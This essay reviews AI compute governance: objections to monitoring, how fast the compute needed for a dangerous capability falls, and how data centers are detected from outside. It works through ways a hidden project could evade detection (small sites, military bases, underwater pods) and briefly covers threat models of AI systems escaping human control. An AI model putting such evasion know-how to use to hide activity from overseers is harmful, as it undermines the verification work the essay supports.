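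The best evidence on this objection would come from how governments treat early, low-stakes violations. The objection would be strong if officials repeatedly received clear reports of violations and reclassified them as misunderstandings. It would be much weaker if governments wrote down in advance which findings would trigger a shutdown, and then acted on those findings even when doing so was against their interests.

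### Harm from the monitoring itself

The other objections say that monitoring would fail. Critics also worry about what happens if it works.

Sastry and colleagues favor using compute to govern AI, but they list many possible harms from doing so. Reports from cloud companies could reveal private information about their customers. AI developers keep their training methods secret, sometimes even from most of their own staff, and thieves could steal those secrets from a regulator's files. A leak could help a rival catch up and make the race more intense. If chips had remote off switches, an attacker might be able to use them too. Whoever controls access to large amounts of compute also gains power over an increasingly important part of the economy. A government could use that power to suppress dissent, or a company could use it to keep out competitors.

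The critique of Plan A is most specific about privacy. The plan would let governments read the traffic in AI data centers, without having to decrypt it, through optical taps, which copy the light signals in network cables. The critic expects people to use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that could read all this traffic would know almost everything that mattered.

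Plan A includes "zero data retention", a promise not to store what consumers ask. But according to the critique, the full promise would cover chips equivalent to at most 100,000 H100s worldwide, less than a tenth of Colossus 2. A weaker, probabilistic version would cover up to 100 million, and as many as 100 billion would have no such protection. The plan has an elaborate deterrent against cheating on compute, but the critic sees nothing in it that would stop a government from quietly dropping the privacy promise.

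Some readers replied that the US government could already, in theory, read conversations with commercial chatbots. Others saw a real difference between requesting a company's records for a legal reason and physically tapping its cables. Kokotajlo answered that the alternatives would be worse for privacy, because fewer companies and countries would have leading AI and the public would see less of how they used it. Kokotajlo also thought the plan would still work acceptably with far more private inference. This concession is important because the plan relied on monitoring inference to counter secret research, and a secret project could hide its work in any inference that the monitors can't read.

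The objection about power is harder to answer with better technology. One commenter argued that every plan to spread power widely has a nearly identical version that leaves it with the governments in charge, and that those governments will prefer that version. Kokotajlo replied that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments sharing control would be far better than a single dictator. Scott Alexander says that if the plan goes ahead, its authors expect about ten companies, in three to six countries, to each have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035.

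Kapoor and Narayanan worry about powers that governments never give back. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. They ask supporters of AI controls where the controls would end, and whether those supporters would accept a ban on downloadable models or limits on where researchers can travel. The question isn't far-fetched, since the MIRI treaty would keep track of where researchers work. In their earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw can affect everyone, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

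### Guardrails and a defense of chip rules

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips that aren't for AI. By their estimate, data center AI chips were less than 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips.
- Protect privacy by design. Regulators could check the identities of only those customers who buy very large amounts of computing time. Future hardware might be able to report whether a computation followed the rules and nothing else.
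- Restrict compute in advance only where later punishment would be no use, as with a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for.
- Review the rules at least once a year, and drop those that no longer serve a purpose.
- Put limits on the regulator into law. These could include court review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

These would help, but the first depends on dangerous projects remaining large. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that proposed identity checks for data center customers stay narrow only because a compute threshold exempts nearly everyone. If small projects become dangerous, governments will either miss them or have to check far more people. The MIRI treaty would already take the second option, since it would cover any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. To the extent that Hooker's argument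 is right, monitoring will have to be more intrusive to be effective.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (July 2026), Alexander argues that critics of Plan A have greatly exaggerated the burden of its chip rules. The United States already registers and inspects the makers and sellers of addictive medicines such as Xanax, much as Plan A would register and inspect chip factories and their customers. This annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a police state. H100 AI chips cost about $40,000 each, so phones and laptops don't contain them. By Plan A's estimate, a secret developer would have to link 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers to train one leading model, which would be impossible to hide.

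Alexander admits to three real costs:

- The chip industry would go from about average to among the most heavily regulated. An expert Alexander consulted thought it would move from the 20th percentile of American industries to the 95th.
- If production of consumer devices grew to about twice its current level, governments might have to limit or tax them until manufacturers redesigned the chips so that they couldn't train AI. At present growth rates this would happen in the mid-2030s.
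- Companies could no longer train new open-weight models (models anyone can download) after 2030. Alexander thinks they might have stopped by then anyway, because of the expense.

Alexander also notes that the Trump administration introduced some similar rules in January 2026, as part of a policy of selling certain chips to China. Chipmakers must check who their customers are, get assurances about physical security and send chips to an outside laboratory for testing. Few people noticed, and Alexander doesn't recall any critic of Plan A objecting.

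This is a convincing answer to the fear that officials would inspect people's laptops. It is less convincing about governments reading what people ask AI systems in data centers. Alexander replies to that concern mainly by saying that companies already read people's conversations. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI revealed that about a dozen of its staff had debated months earlier whether to report the killer's chats to the police, and that the company's leaders had decided not to. A government that could read the chats itself would no longer have to leave such decisions to the company.

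Alexander, who co-wrote Plan A, is less confident about power than the other co-authors. A government could adopt the plan's ban on open-weight models but leave out the requirement that companies share their research, which is meant to make up for the ban.

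## How much computing power a dangerous system needs

Nobody can say how much computing power a dangerous system would need, partly because researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, as Hooker pointed out. But once a developer has reached an ability, researchers can measure how quickly the compute it requires falls. The faster it falls, the sooner a project to repeat a dangerous result would become too small to notice.

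### How fast the requirement falls

The computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls over time. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better training data may explain much of it. They express it as the factor by which the required computing power falls each year.

The figure of 3× a year, which the drafters of the MIRI treaty also used, comes from a 2024 study of language models released between 2012 and 2023. It covers only pre-training, not later stages such as teaching a model to reason at length before it answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which collects the main estimates, reports a 95% confidence interval of 1.5× to 64× for the 3× figure.

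One reason for such wide intervals is that benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) go out of date within a year or two, so old and new models have rarely taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty, and the gap between the two predicts the score. They then related capability to training compute F:

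C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the amount by which capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way. Any improvement that extra compute couldn't explain counted toward b, which rose by 0.297 a year. With k at 0.168, the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But only three families of Meta models had enough data to estimate k. One gives a factor of 4× a year and another gives 20×. The whole range is 1× to 50×.

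MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, it finds the smallest training run that had reached that score by each date, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. Results for individual scores ranged from 2× to 30,000×, which one commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. But when the commenter and the post's author each forecast how far one of these minimums would fall in the following year, the commenter said 13-fold and the author said 20-fold, a smaller disagreement than their argument suggested.

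The 6× and 60× figures differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI was measuring how quickly later developers catch up with an existing ability. Those developers know it can be done, may have read how, and can train on the first model's answers. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on other models' answers because they wanted to measure improvements in the methods themselves. The catch-up rate is more relevant to someone trying to repeat a dangerous result on a small scale, provided they can get the first model's answers.

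Epoch AI's best guess is that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls about 10× a year, counting all stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. Its author says the guess could easily change.

### Why the price of using AI is a poor guide

These rates are easy to confuse with how fast the price of using a model is falling. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, finds that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question, and that less than 18 months later a newer one did as well for 0.04 cents.

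The price of an answer also falls because chips get cheaper and companies undercut one another. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices were falling 5× to 10× a year and attributed only about 3× to better algorithms. A company can also cut its prices by spending more on training, for instance by training a small model for far longer than usual. Prices can therefore fall sharply while the data center used to train the model grows.

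### A project that shrinks

A result that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 29,000 H100s a hundred days. The table shows what the same result would need in three years, using the earlier assumptions about each chip's speed and power.

| Fall per year | Where the rate comes from | Training compute | H100s for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,600 | 5 MW |
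| 3× | 2024 study, pre-training only | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,100 | 1.5 MW |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 130 | 190 kW |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 10²³ FLOP | 30 | 40 kW |
| 20× | MIRI's guess for catching up | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 4 | 5 kW |

Even the project in the top row could rent space in an existing data center. At 3× a year, its chips would fill about 34 racks, and at 10× they would fit in one. The MIRI treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Such a group could achieve a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today just under seven years from now at 3× a year, or a little over three years from now at 10×.

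The rate at which the computing requirement falls matters more than where it starts. If the dangerous ability first took 10²⁸ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, the requirement would reach any given lower level only two years later if it fell 10× a year, or about four years later if it fell 3× a year.

There are good reasons to distrust the lower rows, though. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out nearly six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. At 10× a year, methods should have become about a million times more efficient in that time, which Epoch AI finds hard to reconcile with how similar the two designs are. A rate that fits one or two years of data may not hold for six.

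The 2024 study implied that methods became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for these gains by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together they improved it by only 7.9×, even including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use.

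Much of the missing gain seems to come from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because the switch saves a larger share of compute at larger scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Developers have already made this switch, so another gain of that size would require a comparable invention. If the rest of progress consists of small improvements, the upper rows of the table look more realistic.

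But these experiments were tiny. The largest used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the team extrapolated from there to 10²³. The team also didn't test better data or the later stages of training, where companies have recently put a lot of money and effort. The evidence gives some reason to expect a rate below 10× a year over long periods, but it is too limited to rule 10× out.

Progress could also speed up if AI systems took over AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled whether that could set off an intelligence explosion with no extra chips or researchers. In the model, AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks and get more research out of each unit of compute, and both have to happen fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. The result depended most on the rate of efficiency progress, which is the rate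 in the table. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. The model leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments and training runs. Epoch AI thinks a shortage of training compute could well hold such an explosion back, though it doesn't rule one out.

### Getting a capable system without a large training run

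The table applies to developers who train a model from scratch. A developer can avoid doing so in at least four ways, each of which relies on a large training run that somebody else has already paid for.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of Google's language model BERT while using about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Distillation can copy existing abilities with little compute, but it doesn't by itself produce new ones.

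Distilling a large model also requires access to it, which its owner can refuse. Anthropic reportedly cut off OpenAI's employees from Claude. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argues that estimates of algorithmic progress should include distilled models, because developers will normally use existing models to help build new ones. That is right under current conditions, but if governments or companies closely controlled who could query the best models, an estimate that excluded distillation would be a better guide to what a hidden project could do.

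Downloading a model is easier than training one. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once copies have spread, nobody can prove that all of them have been deleted.

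Recent measurements roughly support Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate that downloadable models trail the best ones by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177. Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average gap at four months for early 2026.

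The gap is probably wider for some of the abilities that matter here. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model is about as good at hacking as closed models were 6 to 7 months earlier. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see and train for. All these figures compare publicly available models. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release.

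These lags are short because companies such as Amazon that can afford large training runs give some of their models away. Some of those models need very little hardware to run. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less.

Theft has no such lag, because a thief who copied the weights of a company's best internal model would have it at once, possibly before any customer did. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, list rival companies, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. Watching data centers from outside would not prevent this, so a large project that everyone can see could still be the source of a hidden one.

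The remaining route is to use more inference compute on a model one already has. Ord's rule of thumb, described earlier, suggests how far this might go in principle. In practice, some costs have been surprisingly low. MIRI cites an experiment in which language models wrote working attacks on software for about $24 per success. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, the open model that is best at hacking. Firefox's developers had published fixes for security flaws but hadn't yet sent them to users. GLM-5.3 turned these fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

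For a well-defined job like that, the computing power needed to run the model hardly limits an attacker. Longer efforts, such as automated AI research, could take many more chips, and Barnett points out that those chips may have to be in large clusters that governments are already monitoring.

### Why the largest projects may stay ahead

Even so, big data centers may continue to matter. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of getting more out of each dollar of compute. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a program to classify images in a standard test with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model than before.

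If a leading AI company, an ordinary firm and a hobbyist each had a fixed budget, better methods would let the company reach a new ability first, then the firm, and finally the hobbyist. By then, the company would have moved on to something better. In reality, the company's budget also grows, and it keeps its best methods secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the most compute-intensive models at about 5× a year. If methods improve at 3× a year for everyone, a project of fixed size gains the equivalent of a 3× increase in compute each year, while the leaders gain the equivalent of 15×.

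If the compute needed for a given result falls 3× a year, a project with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about four years to match the leader's result, even with full access to new methods. At 10× a year, it would need two years. Open-weight models trail by only a few months. For the spread of a dangerous ability over the next year or two, published and stolen weights are therefore a greater concern than small groups training from scratch.

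Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They separated the effect of compute on scores in a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from the effects of release date and developer. Among the best models, compute explained 80 to 90% of performance, and the compute used to train the top scorer grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Among weaker models, methods mattered much more. The smallest training run a major developer needed to reach a modest score of 15% shrank 50-fold, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

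This evidence supports both sides, but for different kinds of model. Leading the field took enormous training runs, while matching an old and fairly poor result soon took very little compute. However, the data stop in March 2025, and the compute estimates mostly reflect pre-training. Epoch AI observed in early 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, so the size of training runs may now matter less for leading models.

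Gundlach and colleagues' experiments also suggest that large builders have an advantage. If the most important inventions help more at larger scales, they widen the lead of whoever has the most chips.

Pilz and colleagues describe two situations where size gives less of an advantage. In some tasks, performance reaches a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more no longer gives a useful lead. Some specialized models also take little computing power to train. By their figures, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP, which one H100 could do in three days. Pilz and colleagues think such biological design tools could play a crucial role in making weapons. If so, the first claim is already false for that danger, at least where the user has the skill to turn a design into a working weapon.

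### Whether danger depends on ability or on being ahead

If the largest projects do stay ahead, how reassuring that is depends on whether the danger is absolute or relative. Absolute danger means that a model that can do a certain thing is dangerous no matter what other models exist. If the danger is relative, the model is dangerous only while it is better than the ones its victims can use to defend themselves.

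Biological weapons look mostly like an absolute danger. Pilz and colleagues observe that even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Hacking looks more relative, because a defender with a better model can find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. But in the Firefox test, an open model months behind the leaders could still do damage because existing fixes hadn't reached users. A defender's lead protects people only if the fixes reach them before attackers gain the ability to exploit the flaws.

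People disagree most about systems that might escape human control. One view is that such a system would be dangerous mainly if it were far ahead of all others, since otherwise people could use comparable systems to contain it. MIRI's researchers think a sufficiently capable system would be lethal no matter who built it or what other systems existed. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do great harm itself, if it could substantially help to build a model that could, or if somebody could modify it to do either. A model could meet this definition well before it could do great harm itself. Once such a model existed, governments would have to monitor even clusters of a few chips.

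A compute threshold that rises with the largest projects would suit a relative danger. For an absolute danger, officials would have to lower the threshold every year, and eventually it would cover ordinary computers. Most of the published evidence suggests that the first claim holds for the most capable system at any given time, but only temporarily for a fixed ability. The hardware needed for a fixed ability might become very easy to hide within about two to seven years, or much sooner if somebody releases the weights.

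Researchers could test whether a danger is relative or absolute by keeping the attacker's model fixed while the defenders upgrade. Each year they would give the same model to people of similar skill and measure how often they succeeded against current defenses, such as an up-to-date company network or the latest screening of DNA orders. The danger would be relative if the success rate kept falling and absolute if it stayed level. If it were absolute, researchers would need to track the smallest training run that produces the ability.

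Existing estimates of that rate come from general benchmarks, and the rate for virology or hacking may differ. A useful study would test the dangerous task itself, include training runs well above 10²³ FLOP, and report the compute behind any teacher model separately. It would also need to record how long defenders take to respond. If hospitals and software companies need two years to prepare for an ability that anyone can download after six months, they will be exposed for a year and a half, however large the first training run was.

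## Finding data centers from outside

Even if a dangerous training run needs a large data center, somebody still has to find the building. Private researchers already do this for the very largest sites. By late November 2026, Epoch AI had mapped 99 AI data centers without inspectors, spy satellites or legal power to demand records. The computing equipment in these data centers can draw 15.7 gigawatts in total, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

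Most of the owners weren't trying to hide their sites, though, and some wanted publicity. It is harder to say how well the same methods would work on a smaller site, or on one its owner wanted to keep secret.

### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI's researchers usually start by searching company announcements, news, social media and older databases for mentions of new sites. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they looked through satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found some large new buildings, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for part of a Meta site in Ohio, they came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

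From above, a data center can look a lot like a warehouse or a factory. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, uses three features together to identify data centers: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation nearby. A big building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse, according to the paper. The federation, a nonprofit, also uses satellite images to study nuclear sites.

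Free pictures from the European satellite Sentinel-2 have a resolution of ten meters, which is enough to date land clearing and new roofs. To count cooling fans, an analyst needs commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less, and a recent one can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may also show how many rows of racks the building will hold.

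Two calculations turn the fans into chips:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × equipment overhead)

IT power is the power used by computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity from its size and the number and width of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The cooling overhead corrects for heat from other sources, such as lights and power supplies. The equipment overhead, often 1.74, covers the rest of each server and the network. Usually nobody has announced the type of chip, so the researchers infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

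The method seems fairly accurate. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. That range slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because they had adjusted the model using the same figures. They expect an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

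Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. The researchers once calculated an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because they mistook its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

### Abilene, building by building

OpenAI's Abilene site has eight buildings. Land clearing for the first two began around May 31, 2024, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. By late June 2025, the first building had its chillers, and racks of Nvidia chips were arriving. A satellite image from September 26, about 16 months after clearing began, showed neatly parked cars outside Building 1 but trucks and construction equipment outside Building 2. Epoch AI concluded that the first building was running and the second wasn't.

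Epoch AI estimates that each building has a total power capacity of 147 megawatts. It used six sources, which drew on company reports, the cooling equipment and the chips, and gave figures from 139 to 190 megawatts. About 103 of the 147 megawatts goes to computing equipment. Epoch AI thinks Building 1 holds about 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the other computing equipment. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so one building has the computing power of about 127,000 H100s, and all eight together have that of 1.02 million.

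In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors it had delivered six buildings with 618 megawatts, or exactly 103 each. The match is reassuring, but it isn't an independent test of estimating power by counting fans, because the 103 figure originally came from Crusoe, the site's developer.

If the estimate relied on cooling alone, it could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, which would put the whole site between 730,000 and 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Even the low end is 25 times what a hundred-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. So the method is easily accurate enough to show whether a site is big enough to matter.

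Outside observation is less reliable for dates. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but a month later a post by Oracle implied that only the first two buildings were operating. The researchers estimated a date of November 1 for the last two buildings, based on how long Building 3 had taken.

### Catching what a company leaves out

The companies behind Abilene announced a lot about it themselves. Catching a company saying something false, or doing something it would rather not discuss, is a harder test.

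In October 2024 the Emirati company Khazna announced it had started work on a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Images from May of that year already showed fenced construction yards at the site. In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were still unfinished in a satellite image from April 3, and that the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the data center by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of the first phase to December 2026.

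Aerial photographs exposed a breach of permit rules at the first Colossus site in Memphis. The permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from a chartered plane in early 2025 showed 35. Musk's company began removing the extra turbines after the public complained, and an image from October 2025 showed 12.

Exhaust gases can also reveal activity. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used a NASA satellite to measure nitrogen oxide emissions from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. They first detected the emissions in December 2025, about two months after the first chips came online. After February, emissions averaged 870 kilograms an hour, roughly 19 times the rate they would expect from the permit for the plant's permanent turbines. By August 2026 the company had installed 69 temporary turbines,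 and as of late July only 14 of them had the pollution controls that the permit assumed.

At the expected rate, the satellite data would have shown nothing. A builder who wanted to stay hidden could therefore install the controls or take power from the grid. Gauld and colleagues also had to average two weeks of observations at a time and compare them with images of the same site from before the turbines arrived. This method works for checking a known site, but it would be much harder to use to find an unknown one.

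### How much of the world's AI compute is on the map

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) covered 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with 44% of the worldwide total. The estimated share for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

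The 46% figure is not the chance that a new site will be found, because the researchers generally map the largest sites first and leave out most of those that opened before 2024. Much of the missing 54% is probably in ordinary data centers that nobody has mapped yet. Sales records, which trace chips to their owners, account for a larger share. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* expresses confidence that the map includes most of the record-holding sites from 2024 through 2028. That is plausible for commercial sites, but nobody can count the sites that remain undiscovered.

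The map is most detailed in the United States, where local governments typically put permits online and companies report to their investors. It shows 15 sites in Texas and seven each in Ohio and Virginia. Globaia's *The Build-out* notes that only three of the 86 sites were Chinese and attributes this to the limits of what can be verified from open sources. The count therefore does not show how much China is building.

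Analysts can still learn a lot about Chinese sites from satellite images. Epoch AI concluded that buildings at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia were operating, based partly on colored streaks that moving fans leave in the images and later on water vapor over the cooling towers. Only two of the site's three zones had the heavy cooling typical of AI.

Ownership is harder to establish without paperwork. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 221 megawatts of IT power. It lists ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as the owner and user of the chips, but marks both claims as "speculative". Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) has a separate map of Chinese AI data centers. The report is harder to check because Strider, a commercial intelligence firm, contributed proprietary data.

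The Gulf may be somewhere in between. Khazna publicized its project, and public images were good enough to contradict what it said. But the Federation of American Scientists lists the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, along with China, as countries with low transparency. Some substations in the Emirates are indoors because of the heat, which hides one of the three visual clues.

### How small a site has to be to disappear

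*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how each detection method fails as sites get smaller. The table combines the paper's description of the cooling equipment with the training run each site could complete in a hundred days, under the assumptions used earlier.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Training run | Visible cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Large rows of chillers or cooling towers |
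| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Cooling towers or big chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP | Ordinary air-conditioning units beside a 12-meter container |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts and may fail below that. Their evidence includes a program by Joshua Clymer that classifies images of buildings. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. As they acknowledge, one small study is weak evidence for a general limit, and intelligence agencies may do better. Recognizing a data center in a picture is also easier than searching a whole country for one.

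That difference may explain why Epoch AI worries about sites ten times as large. Below about 100 megawatts, a data center may never appear in the news or in a database, so nobody would think to examine satellite images of it. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 40 megawatts. An analyst could recognize a site of that size but might never look at it. A run the size of GPT-4's would need only about 8 megawatts with H100s, which is below the limit for satellites.

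Even a big site can be hard to recognize. One of Amazon's standard data centers can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as more power goes into the same space.

### Secrecy about sites in plain view

Companies often conceal who is building a data center or what the building is for, but not the site itself. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states. For most of the proposals, local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. A university study found such agreements in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers. In Farmington, Minnesota, planning went on for six months before residents knew the project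 was a data center.

Some of these secrets came out anyway. In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who wouldn't name himself or the company he represented offered a farmer $10 million for 250 acres. Records from a regional power cooperative later showed that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. Near Tucson, Arizona, a leak and a public records request connected Amazon to a secret $3.6 billion proposal. Journalists heard about these cases, so they don't show how often secrecy succeeds.

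In January 2026 the developer Applied Digital announced that it had broken ground on a 430-megawatt campus, but didn't say where. Data Center International's *Applied Digital breaks ground on 430 MW ‘Delta Forge 1’ AI campus* cites The Register's explanation that earlier projects had met local opposition, and that the company wanted to give officials time to prepare for media attention. Louisiana Economic Development's *Central Louisiana Secures $3.6 Billion Applied Digital AI Factory Campus* later gave the location as Rapides Parish, and named the utility that would supply the power and a state tax exemption the company had qualified for. A developer can keep a location from the public for a time, but it can't take a project like this far without telling a utility and some officials.

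Even an analyst who has identified a data center and its owner generally can't tell who rents the chips or how much of the site each customer uses, because the rental contracts are often secret.

### Military bases and underground sites

A government could put a data center on a military base. The base already has fences and guards, and the military has little reason to publish building permits. A satellite could still photograph the cooling equipment, but analysts would have less supporting evidence and more possible explanations for a new building.

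The builder of an underground data center still has to dig the site, bring in power and get rid of the heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that governments already have ways to detect underground construction with geophysical sensors. It also suggests using infrared images, because a working data center may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters.

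Heat is less useful evidence if the operator can spread it out. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers computers in pods under the sea. Satellites have tracked warm water from a 5,900-megawatt Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant releases its water at the surface in one place. Heat from deep, scattered pods would mix with much more water on its way up. The HotSat-2 satellite wouldn't solve this, because it lacks the infrared bands scientists use to measure the sea's absolute temperature.

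Nearly all the successes described so far involve sites that their owners weren't seriously trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealing 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but they don't rule it out.

### Who would notice, and how early

The public can usually learn of a data center site planned for hundreds of megawatts once workers clear the land. The clearing came about 16 months before the first building was running at Abilene, but less than eight months before the first chips were running at Colossus 2. Commercial satellite images may arrive late, and clouds can block the view. If a company converts an existing building, outsiders may see no sign of it until the company installs new cooling or power equipment. To find sites below about 100 megawatts, outsiders rely heavily on information from people who know about them.

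A government can learn about a large site on its own territory much sooner, because the site normally needs a power connection. The new load in Kentucky appeared in the cooperative's records about six years before the customer wanted it. A government can also demand tax records, inspect the building and ask the operator who its customers are.

But one part of a government may not know what another part knows. County officials had signed a nondisclosure agreement about the Amazon project, so Tucson's city leaders learned little about it until late in the process, even though the city's own utilities would have supplied its water and power.

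Utility records are also less useful for small sites. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. A 0.1-megawatt site would be hard to pick out from millions of ordinary commercial customers. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers use power steadily day and night, but so do some factories and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 large American mining sites. A data center with its own gas turbines might not show up in the utility's records at all.

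A rival state has no right to another country's utility or tax records. It relies on national technical means, its own ways of watching without consent, such as satellites and intercepted communications, and it can also recruit informants. Aircraft could take closer pictures, but the other country can refuse to let them in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using information from companies that supply data centers, since these buildings need many specialized parts besides chips. It also proposes inspecting suspicious sites, which would require an agreement.

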